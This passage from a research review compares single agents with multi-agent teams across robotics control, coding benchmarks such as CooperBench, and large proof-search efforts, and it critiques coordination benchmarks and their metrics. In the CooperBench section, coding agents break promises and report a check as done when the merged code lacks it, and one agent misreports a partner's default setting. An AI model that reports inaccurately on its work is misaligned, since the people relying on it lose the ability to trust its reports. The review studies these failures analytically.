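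OpenAI could have tested both points. Training with the same algorithm and budget, but limiting each hero to what it could see for itself, would have shown whether scale can make up for divided information. To test play with unfamiliar partners, OpenAI could have teamed up OpenAI Five and Rerun, two strong networks it already had from separate training runs. Berner and colleagues report how the two did as opponents, but not as teammates.

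## The same task given to one agent and to several

OpenAI Five had five players and AlphaStar had one commander, but they played different games, so comparing them does not show how much performance is lost when a task is divided among several agents. It is cleaner to compare one agent with several on the same task. Researchers have done this with simulated robots, whose joints can have one controller or many, and with programming work, which one AI agent can do alone or share with another.

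### Handing out a robot's joints

MuJoCo is a physics simulator. In its standard reinforcement learning tasks, one agent makes a simulated robot run, hop or swim by controlling the motors in its joints. Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, turned these into team tasks called multi-agent MuJoCo. They represented each robot as a graph, with joints as points and body segments as the lines between them, then divided the graph among several agents. Each agent controls only the joints in its part.

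| Robot | Ways of dividing it |
|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 agents with 1 joint each |
| HalfCheetah | 2 agents with 3 joints each, or 6 agents with 1 |
| Ant | 2 agents with 4 joints each, or 4 agents with 2 |
| Humanoid | 1 agent with 9 joints and 1 with 8 |

Dividing control of a robot among several agents has practical benefits. Signals inside a real machine can arrive late or not at all, and a limb that can act on local information may keep working when a sensor elsewhere breaks. Peng and colleagues also wanted to study coordination by itself. Separate robots have to explore a space as well as cooperate, which makes it hard to tell whether poor exploration or poor cooperation caused a failure.

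The main experiments in the FACMAC paper, though, compared only multi-agent methods and included no single controller. FACMAC combines the agents' values through a mixing network, as QMIX does, and updates all the agents' policies together. It beat MADDPG, an older method that updates each agent separately, and the gap was largest on a worm-like robot with ten agents.

Peng and colleagues used a small game to explain why separate updates can fail. Two agents each choose a number. The reward rises along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and everywhere else the agents receive a small penalty that grows with distance from (0, 0). An agent that moves away from (0, 0) alone leaves the path and loses reward. If training updates each agent as though the other's choice were fixed, neither moves. MADDPG got stuck at this point, but reliably found the best point once it updated both agents together.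 Independent learners get stuck in the climbing game for the same reason.

On the worm-like robot, joint updates made no difference with two agents but helped FACMAC significantly with ten. The performance lost by dividing a body among agents therefore depends on the number of agents and on how the algorithm trains them.

### One learner for each limb

The experiments in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* include the missing single controller. They use the goal-reaching method that outperformed MAPPO in the 10-agent SMACv2 battles. The method trains a network to distinguish states that really followed an action from states picked at random. The network's output indicates how likely an action is to lead to the goal, and the policy learns to choose actions with high scores. The method also trains the agent as if the states it reached had been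 its goals, so it can learn even from failed attempts.

In one version, a single policy moves all of a robot's joints. In the other, a separate agent moves each limb and sees only the parts of the robot near it. The robot has to move its center of mass to within half a meter of a target placed at random up to 10 meters away. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends at the target. The table gives each method's best average score during training, over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

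| Robot | One controller | One agent per limb | IPPO, one agent per limb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 235 (35) | 271 (30) | 7 (9) |
| HalfCheetah | 903 (22) | 902 (12) | 0 (0) |
| Humanoid | 0.2 (0.3) | 3.4 (0.9) | 0 (0) |

The learning curves show that the divided robots learned faster and succeeded earlier on two of the three tasks, and ended with a higher score on one. The researchers suggest that dividing the robot narrows the search, because each agent only has to find a good way to move its own limb. For example, if each of the Ant's eight joints had three settings, one controller would have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations to choose from at every step, while an agent in charge of one leg would have 3² = 9.

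The evidence for this is thin. The Ant's advantage is about one standard deviation, and a Humanoid that spends 3 steps in 1,000 at the target has barely learned the task. The limb agents also share one network, so each Ant step gives that network four examples of how to move a leg, while the single controller gets one example of how to move the whole body. The faster learning could come from this reuse of experience rather than from a narrower search. Training a separate network for each limb would help distinguish the two explanations.

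IPPO received a reward only at the target and probably never reached it often enough to learn, which would explain its near-zero scores. The goal-reaching method succeeded with the same division of the task among agents, so IPPO's scores don't show that the division caused the failure.

Comparisons in simpler settings give mixed results. A single learner solves the climbing game, but in the mazes used by Sunehag and colleagues, a central controller did worse than a divided team. Dividing control seems to help when there are too many combinations of actions to search and each agent can improve mostly by itself. It hurts when the value of one agent's action depends heavily on what another does at the same moment. The tied scores on HalfCheetah suggest that these two effects can cancel out.

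### Practising alone first

Much of what a team has to learn, one agent could learn alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Solo to Symphony*, used this to speed up team training:

1. They trained one agent on a solo version of the task until it stopped improving, and recorded a million steps of its behavior.
2. They trained a network to imitate the recording, froze it, and gave it to every member of the team.
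3. During team training, the program cuts each agent's observation into pieces that look like the solo task. An agent that sees three landmarks gets three such pieces, and the frozen network proposes a move for each.
4. A selector learns which proposal to follow, and an editor learns to make a limited correction to it.

They added this to two existing CTDE algorithms, MATD3 and HATD3, and tested it on nine tasks, with three runs each. In Spread, where five agents must each cover a different landmark, it raised the final score by more than 20%. With a long swimming robot divided among three agents, HATD3 reached a return of about 300 after 1 million steps instead of 1.6 million, although the final scores were similar. When three HalfCheetahs had to run tied together, HATD3's final score rose by 84%. When two walking robots had to carry a package, the gain was 92% for HATD3 but 12% for MATD3.

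Two further tests show which part of each task was new to agents trained alone. In Spread with three agents, the team did well even when the editor could make no corrections, so the agents already knew how to move and only had to learn who should go where. When they picked landmarks at random, they often clashed. With two HalfCheetahs tied together, the uncorrected solo policy could not control the robots. Teamwork is not the only difficulty there, because the team version also changes the robots' mass and adds the pull of the elastic tendons between them.

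The savings in team training don't account for the solo practice. For the swimming robot, the method saved about 600,000 steps of team training but needed a million recorded solo steps, plus the steps used to train the soloist. The method is worthwhile only where solo experience is much easier to collect than team experience, which Wang and colleagues argue is often the case. Still, their results show that part of the difficulty of learning as a team comes from learning the basic skill.

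### Two programmers and one code base

Unlike these learners, language-model agents in a team have finished training, and their weights stay fixed while they work. A partner's behavior doesn't shift because of learning, and there is no shared reward to divide, so non-stationarity and credit assignment, in the sense used so far, do not arise. The agents still have private information, and each can still be wrong about what its partner will do. They resemble solo policies put into a team without further training.

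Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested coding agents on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four languages. Each task is to add two compatible features to the same code. In 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features change overlapping parts of that code. In the paired setting, two agents running the same model each build one feature in separate copies of the code. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's work. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo setting, one agent builds both features.

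The table shows the share of tasks in which both features passed their tests.

| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

With the two strongest models, pairs of agents succeeded about 25% of the time, about half the solo rate, which Khatua and colleagues call the "curse of coordination". The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. They suggest that an agent has effort to spare for coordinating on easy tasks, but no longer does as tasks get harder.

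Letting the agents talk didn't help them pass the tests, though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messages, and Claude pairs did slightly worse with them (25.9% against 27.3%). Messages did raise the share of GPT-5 pairs whose changes passed after an ordinary merge, with no special treatment of conflicts, from 14% to 20%. Pairs that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

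The agents' messages were mostly about where to edit the code and seldom about what it should do. In one task, both agents had to extend a function that groups items in a list. One was to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and files. The second agent wrongly reported that the first option was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

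Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by hand and sorted them by cause:

- In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but went on as if the partner's code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One announced a check at particular lines and later reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example when a direct question got no answer.

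Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take more in total than the solo agent, and a shortage of steps doesn't explain the pairs' low scores. But the experiment changed more than the number of agents. A solo agent can run both features together and fix whatever breaks, while neither member of a pair ever sees the merged code. A single agent that had to write the two features in separate copies, without running them together, might also fail often. Testing a single agent this way would show how much of the gap comes from having two agents and how much from writing the features separately.

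Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each new agent brought a new feature to build, part of this fall is expected, because more features had to work. A 69% chance that two features both work corresponds to about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four. The measured scores are still well below both figures.

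### Later models with a lead agent

The same project repeated the test in May 2026 with GPT-5.5, a newer model. CooperBench (2026) reports results for pairs of agents that could share their changes through Git, a standard tool for tracking versions of code, and for teams led by one agent.

| Setting | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equal partners sharing Git | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
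| Lead and member, with all tools | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, without a fixed protocol | 403 of 651 (62%) | 4 min 6 s |

Equal partners were now 5 points behind the single agent, compared with 20 points for GPT-5 in January. Both the model and the way the agents shared code had changed, so the improvement can't be credited to either change alone. Sharing code also caused a new failure in about a third of the pairs, where both agents ended up with identical code, often because each had copied the other's work and one of the two features had been lost.

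The lead agent solved part of this problem by building its own feature, combining it with the member's changes and rerunning the tests. This added about two minutes after the member had finished, so the team was slower than one agent even though its agents worked in parallel. In a test on 50 tasks, the team passed 62% with all its tools, 42% without its shared task list and 33% without its shared notepad.

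The size of the team's advantage is uncertain. If the tasks missing from the team's total counted as failures, its advantage over the single agent would shrink from 6 points to about 4. With different agent software, a team with a lead agent passed 29 of 50 tasks and a single agent passed 28, a difference CooperBench treats as noise. The project's later page, *CooperAgents* (2026), gives the solo score as 48% instead of 56%, which would make the team's advantage 14 points. Even if the 14-point figure is right, the team does better by letting one member see and test everything, much as a central controller would.

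### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same in all 260 set-ups, so each team had to divide the budget that a single agent had to itself.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, which splits into parts that agents can research separately, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. In web browsing, a team of equals gained 9%. In a planning task where every step depends on the previous ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. (These are relative changes, so a rise from 20% to 36% would count as 80%.)

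Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination still used up part of the budget. That threshold is at best a rough guide, since a single agent scored 56% on CooperBench and the team with a lead still scored slightly higher. Kim and colleagues also found that errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked the results, but only about 4-fold when a coordinator checked them. A statistical model they fitted to these results picked the best arrangement for 87% of the set-ups held back for testing, although it explained only 37% of the variation in scores.

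Many reported advantages of teams disappear when the single agent gets the same amount of computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents and teams on questions that require combining several facts, giving both the same number of "thinking tokens", the units of text a model writes while reasoning. Its argument starts from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. A message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the sender had, and it usually contains less. So if a single agent makes perfect use of the information it has read, a team with the same number of tokens can't do better. A team can catch up when the single agent uses its information badly or when the team uses more tokens.

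The results fit this argument. *PACE* (2026), a review of many such comparisons, found that teams scored 0.077 higher on average with only 100 thinking tokens, which cut a single agent's reasoning short. The single agent was ahead from 500 tokens upwards, by 0.012 at 500 and by 0.023 to 0.035 between 1,000 and 10,000.

Across the studies in the review, teams did worse on average than a single agent, whether or not the single agent could make several attempts. Teams beat a single agent that answered once in 37% of 358 comparisons, and one that could make several attempts in 24% of 360. One study supplied 180 of the 358 comparisons, so these percentages depend a good deal on its choice of tasks. *PACE* also recommends giving both sides any tool that checks answers, because otherwise a gain from checking can look like a gain from teamwork.

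On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 alone and 91.9 in a mode that delegates work to other agents, according to OpenAI figures published in R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The extra agents also use more computation, so the 3-point gain may not be due to their cooperation.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a team of about 10,000 language-model agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The agents proved that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts smoothly and only a smooth outside force acts on it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), this took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens of output. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution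 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

To avoid putting all the effort into one idea, OpenAI told some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. It also gave the agents a solution to a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours.

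This task suits a large team much better than CooperBench does. When agents search for a proof, one success is enough and the failures of the others do no harm. When two agents build features for the same program, both have to succeed and their work has to fit together. A proof can also go through a computer check at the end, so agents don't have to take one another's claims on trust. (GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning this proof into a form a computer could check.)

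OpenAI did not report a single-agent run, so the result does not show how much the team added. The model was also new and stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a version trained further during the work. An equal-budget test with one agent isn't practical, because a single agent working at the same speed would need about a century to match 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. OpenAI could instead run 10,000 agents that can't exchange messages or findings. If one of them also found a proof, the team's success would be due more to the number of attempts than to cooperation.

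## What audits of many benchmarks found

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of one game at a time. Some researchers have instead examined the benchmarks to find out what a good score requires. Tessera and colleagues built a small game in 2025 to show how a benchmark can fail to measure what it is meant to measure, and in 2026 they audited 37 existing tasks.

### Agents that choose what they have to predict

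In the Prediction Game, four agents sit in a ring. At every step, each agent picks one of four actions and guesses what the other three will pick. It sees only the previous actions of its two neighbors. The team earns reward for correct guesses, up to about 10 per episode, so success seems to require a good model of the other agents.

Tessera and colleagues trained four IPPO agents together, each with its own network. Some networks had memory and some did not. "Blind" versions of both kinds received neither observations nor their own past actions. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones. Each scripted agent cycles through actions, repeating each one for a few steps, and starts every episode at a random point in the cycle.

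| Network | Score with training partners | Score after two scripted agents join |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| With memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents did almost as well as the others because the agents choose what they have to predict. If all four settle on fixed patterns of actions, each can guess correctly without looking. The agents that could see had also largely settled on fixed patterns, and their actions depended little on what they observed.

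The scores after the swap are close to what this explanation predicts. If each guess counts separately, a remaining learner that still guesses the other one correctly and guesses the two newcomers at random is right (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3 = 50% of the time.

Next, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents from scratch alongside two scripted partners. Because the cycles began at random points, no fixed plan could work. The networks with memory learned to recognize and predict the cycles, those without memory did worse, and the blind agents failed. They conclude that the benchmark, rather than the algorithm, needs re-evaluation when it lets agents coordinate through such shortcuts.

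The experiment supports part of this conclusion. The learner stayed the same while the task changed, so the networks were able to watch their partners when the task required it. A test on which blind agents earn about 90% of the top score also can't show whether agents model one another.

But the scripted partners never learn, so to the learners they are part of the environment, like the computer-controlled paddle in Pong. Remembering a fixed cycle is a skill that a single agent needs too. The experiment does not show that IPPO can infer the behaviour of a partner that is also adapting, which is harder. The sharp drop after the swap also measures an ability that training never rewarded, and in Hanabi better training methods restored that ability without changing the game. The algorithm is therefore part of the problem if the goal is to cooperate with new partners. Tessera and colleagues tested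 only IPPO without parameter sharing, and they suggest trying shared networks and centralised critics next.

They found a related weakness in MaBrax, a fast version of the tasks in which several agents each control part of a simulated robot. On some robots, blind agents still earned a non-trivial return, even without the time step that the open-loop StarCraft policies received.

### How the 2026 audit measured teamwork

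Tessera and colleagues audited 37 scenarios by training IPPO and MAPPO on them, with and without memory, in ten runs each. The scenarios came from the particle environments, SMAX (a fast imitation of the StarCraft battles), MaBrax, Hanabi and both versions of Overcooked. They tuned the settings for each scenario, then examined the trained policies with several measures.

The memory gap is the difference in return J between agents with and without memory:

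memory gap = J(with memory) − J(without memory)

The other measures use mutual information. I(X ; Y) is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. The conditional form I(X ; Y | Z) is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. Below, h is everything an agent has seen and done before the current step, o is its current observation, a is its current action, and i and j label two agents.

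Private information flow measures how much agent i's information helps to predict agent j's action, beyond what j itself knows:

private information flow = I(hᵢ, oᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ)

Same-moment coupling measures how far two simultaneous actions go together when the agents' present observations don't explain the match:

same-moment coupling = I(aᵢ ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ)

If the two robots in the corridor see the same scene every round but have both learned to alternate between left and right, one robot's action reveals the other's, and the coupling is one bit. If both always keep left, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the measured coupling is zero even though they follow a perfectly rigid convention.

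Influence over time measures how much agent i's past helps to predict agent j's next action, averaged over the steps of an episode:

influence over time = average of I(hᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ)

This formula leaves out j's present observation, so it can reflect either a message that i has just sent or a simple physical effect, such as i blocking j's path.

Tessera and colleagues counted memory as helpful if the memory gap passed a statistical test and the agents' actions depended on their history. For the other three measures, they shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and recalculated the measure. They counted the property as present if the real value was higher than the average shuffled value for at least one agent under at least one training method.

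An unrelated pair of agents could pass this test about half the time by chance, and taking the best result from several agents and methods makes a false positive more likely. The counts for these three measures therefore rest on a looser test than the count for memory.

### What the audit found

The table shows the number of scenarios in which each property was present.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helped | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time |
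|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory raised the return in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43%, although the agents' actions depended on their history in all 37. Only the particle environments, which are among the simplest tasks in the audit, met every criterion in every scenario. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents can often succeed on popular benchmarks without the reasoning about hidden information and partners that the Dec-POMDP model describes.

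Memory may also have failed to help in some benchmarks because networks with memory are harder to train. A network with memory can in principle do anything that one without memory can, since it can ignore its memory. Yet it scored 220 points lower in Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages kitchen and about 1,000 lower on the divided Ant robot. Such losses must come from difficulty in training the larger network, and the same difficulty could hide a benefit from memory elsewhere. In OvercookedV2, for example, remembering the recipe might be expected to help a cook who has seen it, but memory did not help in any of the 11 kitchens.

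Hanabi may be a different case. Tessera and colleagues noted in 2025 that their version of the game lists every discarded card in each observation, so players have less to remember. Agents with and without memory scored nearly the same in both studies.

Private information flow appeared in 20% of scenarios in Overcooked and 82% in OvercookedV2, whose designers deliberately hid information from the cooks. Tessera and colleagues treat this rise as a check that the measure works. However, they trained only IPPO on the original game but both algorithms on the new one, which gave the property more chances to appear. In the StarCraft-style games, the share was 67% for both the old and the redesigned maps, although the audit included only three of the redesigned ones.

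The formula also has a problem, because its exact value is zero for any team under decentralised execution. Agent j chooses its action from its own history and observation alone, so given a complete record of both, nothing that agent i knows could improve the prediction. Positive values must come from estimating the quantity with limited data and a summary of each agent's history. They may still indicate that the agents' behavior is linked in complicated ways, but they don't directly measure how much one agent needs another's information. This may be why Hanabi, a game built on private information, showed none.

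A separate experiment better supports the audit's general approach. When the researchers added random noise to the agents' observations, performance fell more in Spread, where actions depended strongly on observations, than in a task where that dependence was weaker.

The audit's main limitation, which Tessera and colleagues acknowledge, is that its measures describe what IPPO and MAPPO learned, not what each task demands. In the climbing game, for example, agents that settle on the payoff of 7 play the same action every round, so every information measure would be zero, although coordination is the game's only difficulty. The Hanabi result also depends on the training settings. The audit used an entropy bonus of 0.01, the low setting that led to private signals in the experiments by Forkel and colleagues, and a higher bonus might have produced a different profile.

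### Teams with equal scores and different habits

Two teams can earn the same return in different ways. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a task in which agents divide up jobs scattered across a map. If several agents choose the same job, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose that time step. The researchers counted these conflicts and the agents left idle, and compared pairs of algorithms in nine versions of the task.

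In 121 of 276 comparisons, the two algorithms' returns were within 1% of each other. Despite these similar returns, one team had at least twice as many idle agents per decision as the other in 38 of the 121, and in nine, one of the two counts differed at least fivefold.

Whether these conflicts matter is less clear. Cardei and colleagues retrained three algorithms with a penalty for agents that lost a conflict. Conflicts fell by 22% for one algorithm, 12% for QMIX and 4% for independent Q-learning, but the return from the task itself changed by less than 0.4%. An agent that loses a conflict can usually choose again at the next step, so conflicts do little harm here. They would matter more on a task where a conflict damages a robot or blocks an aisle.

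Conflict counts helped show why a larger task is harder. On a larger map with the same agents and jobs, returns fell sharply while conflict rates barely changed, so the lower scores came mainly from longer journeys. Adding agents generally increased conflicts, and the effect on return depended on the algorithm. Similar counts could help show whether a low score in SMACv2 comes from varied armies or from poor teamwork.

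Cardei and colleagues also tested two established benchmarks. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food, and some items can be lifted only by several agents together. With two agents that each saw the whole grid, independent Q-learning, which has no components designed for teams, earned a return of 0.994, compared with 0.984 for MAPPO. It also made 65% fewer failed attempts to lift food and collected the food 16% faster.

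In the robotic warehouse, robots fetch shelves through shared aisles and earn reward only for deliveries. In one layout, MAPPO's four robots collided far less than IPPO's, mainly because they did so little. They made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for IPPO. Collision counts therefore have to be read alongside the return.

### Agents that disagree about the future

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting positions from which a trained team will do badly. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same return from the same situation. If one predicts 100 and another 20, at least one of them is probably wrong. The Q-value gap adds up these differences over all pairs of agents:

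D(s) = sum over pairs of | max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ |

where each maximum is the agent's value for its best action. The method calculates D for a starting position and runs the episode only if D is unusually large, normally above the 90th percentile. This costs almost nothing, because no one has to play the episode first.

Gross and colleagues tested independently trained Q-learners on a task where a speaker guides a listener. They defined a failure as a return in the lowest 5% under random testing.

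| Way of choosing starting positions | Episodes that failed |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.0% |
| At random, keeping those with a large Q-value gap | 11.4% |
| Genetic search for low returns | 10.8% |
| Genetic search with the Q-value gap | 22.7% |

The results varied by task and training method. In Spread, three agents sharing one network failed less often from positions with a large gap than from random ones (3.4% against 5.0%). Poorly trained agents also gave misleading signals because their value estimates were unreliable. In a game with zombies, where starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward, the gap made no practical difference.

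A large gap between agents' expected returns is a warning that the team may do badly, but it doesn't prove miscoordination. Agents with different private views can reasonably expect different returns, as when the speaker knows the goal and the listener does not. The definition of failure also includes positions that are hard for any team. Researchers can't apply the method to IPPO or MAPPO without changes because it needs a separate value for each agent's actions, which PPO doesn't provide.

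### Rankings that change with the task

If benchmarks measured a general ability to cooperate, an algorithm that led on one would usually do well on others. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with eleven algorithms on tasks without opposing teams. They used the image-based games, such as Entombed and Cooperative Pong, as well as foraging, the warehouse, Spread, Overcooked and Pressure Plate, in which agents open a series of locked rooms by standing on plates.

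The table shows average returns for six of the algorithms, where higher is better. MAA2C is an actor-critic method with a centralised critic, and QPLEX is a more flexible relative of QMIX. EMC rewards agents for curiosity, and MASER sets them intermediate goals. Both had done well on StarCraft battles with rare rewards.

| Task | MAPPO | MAA2C | QMIX | QPLEX | EMC | MASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
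| Foraging, 2 agents, 12 × 12 grid | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Foraging, 7 agents, 30 × 30 grid | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, smallest layout | 17.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spread, 4 agents | −971 | −1,190 | −1,278 | −767 | −1,216 | −969 |
| Spread, 8 agents | −5,926 | −5,962 | −6,414 | −13,260 | −6,219 | −6,243 |
| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −136 | −282 | −211 | −652 | −4,518 | −88 |
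| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −494 | −547 | −3,462 | −5,184 | −12,348 | −5,257 |

EMC and MASER usually did worse than the standard methods, even on tasks with rare rewards, where extra exploration should help. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the two methods using Q-values to guide exploration, since those values are uninformative until agents have earned some reward. QPLEX was best in Spread with four agents but far behind with eight. Methods that split one team value among the agents generally did worse as teams grew, although the larger foraging tasks also had bigger grids, which would have made them harder even for a single agent.

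The main objection is that Papadopoulos and colleagues barely tuned the settings. The newer methods ran with settings their inventors had recommended for challenging tasks, which often meant StarCraft. MAPPO, MAA2C and QMIX used the defaults of a software library that already included foraging, the warehouse and Spread, so those defaults may have suited these tasks better. Yu and colleagues had shown that settings can matter a lot, as better tuning raised QMIX's win rate in Corridor from 1% to 84%. The study therefore shows that a lead on StarCraft does not necessarily carry over to other tasks, but not that the newer ideas are worse.

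Papadopoulos and colleagues list Overcooked's Coordination Ring kitchen among the most challenging tasks, and all ten algorithms with a reported score there got about zero after 100 million steps. But in the 2026 audit by Gessler and colleagues, ordinary PPO agents scored 214 in the same kitchen when playing with their training partners. Differences in the reward may explain this. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe theirs as sparse, while Gessler and colleagues used extra rewards for intermediate steps early in Overcooked training. Scores near zero throughout one study are therefore weak evidence that a task is beyond current methods.

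Training time can also change which method looks best. Each algorithm trained for the same number of steps on a given task, but in the warehouse MAPPO took about 12 hours and EMC took 19 days. A researcher with a fixed computing budget could have tried many MAPPO settings in the time one EMC run took.

Published comparisons rarely reveal such differences. According to Cardei and colleagues, *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, found that papers on cooperative learning mostly report return, reward or win rate, and often use only one type of measure for an environment. Tessera and colleagues cite the same work for their procedure, which tests agents over 32 episodes after every 5% of training. Regular testing makes scores easier to compare, but agents can still earn the same return through memorised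 moves, a private convention or real teamwork.

### A limit that training cannot remove

In *Position*, Lee, Sathish and colleagues (October 2026) argue that part of the gap can't be closed with better algorithms. They criticise centralised training with decentralised execution for teams such as warehouse robots, whose operator already monitors every robot. If goals or conditions change after training, the agents have no channel through which to realign. Lee and colleagues call this limit "structural rather than algorithmic", because more training cannot supply information that never reaches the agents.

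They illustrate it with N identical agents that each choose one of N lanes. An agent alone in a lane earns the team 1, and each agent in a shared lane costs it c. If the agents can't tell themselves apart, they all follow the same rule, and the only stable rule is to choose at random. An agent then has its lane to itself with probability

(1 − 1/N)^(N−1)

With four agents, this is 42%, so at c = 1 the expected team reward is 4 × (0.42 − 0.58), or about −0.6. If a coordinator assigns the lanes, the team earns 4. Without a coordinator, about 63% of the agents collide in very large teams.

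As in the XOR game, giving each agent a number solves this version, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore add a second version in which the correct assignment changes every 25 steps and only the coordinator can see it. The coordinator sends each agent its new lane every k steps. If k is at most 25, the team recovers within about k steps of a change. With a larger k, the coordinator misses changes and leaves agents with outdated lanes. If the coordinator fails, the agents keep following its last signal, and performance drops most in the teams that relied on it most.

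They propose "centralized training and mixed execution" for such settings. A coordinator occasionally sends each agent a goal or role, and the agent handles the details from what it sees locally. They also want benchmarks to measure how quickly a team recovers after its objective changes, because current ones mostly have fixed goals and short episodes.

Defenders of current methods can reply that the second game is set up so that only a design with a coordinator can win, because only the coordinator sees the information that determines success. Agents can sometimes realign without a coordinator if the environment gives them feedback. For example, GPT-6 Astra's programs did well with unfamiliar partners in the OvercookedV2 kitchens where cooks can see whether a delivery was correct. Agents in the lane game might likewise notice a collision and try another lane. Lee and colleagues tested their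 proposal only in these small examples, not on an established benchmark.

Critics can also object that a coordinator changes the problem instead of solving it, because it makes the team more like a single agent. A higher score with a coordinator would not show that the agents had become better at cooperating when each has different information.

Supporters of the proposal can answer that a benchmark should match the problem people need to solve. Lee and colleagues point to industrial robot fleets, one with more than a million robots, where a central planner already assigns tasks and routes while each robot handles its own movements. If robots can receive instructions from a central planner, a test that forbids this makes the task harder for no practical reason. That restriction may partly explain the low scores in the StarCraft challenge with hidden enemies.

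Which side is right therefore depends partly on where the agents will work. Lee and colleagues accept that training agents together and then having them act separately is appropriate when the agents interact weakly or communication is unreliable.
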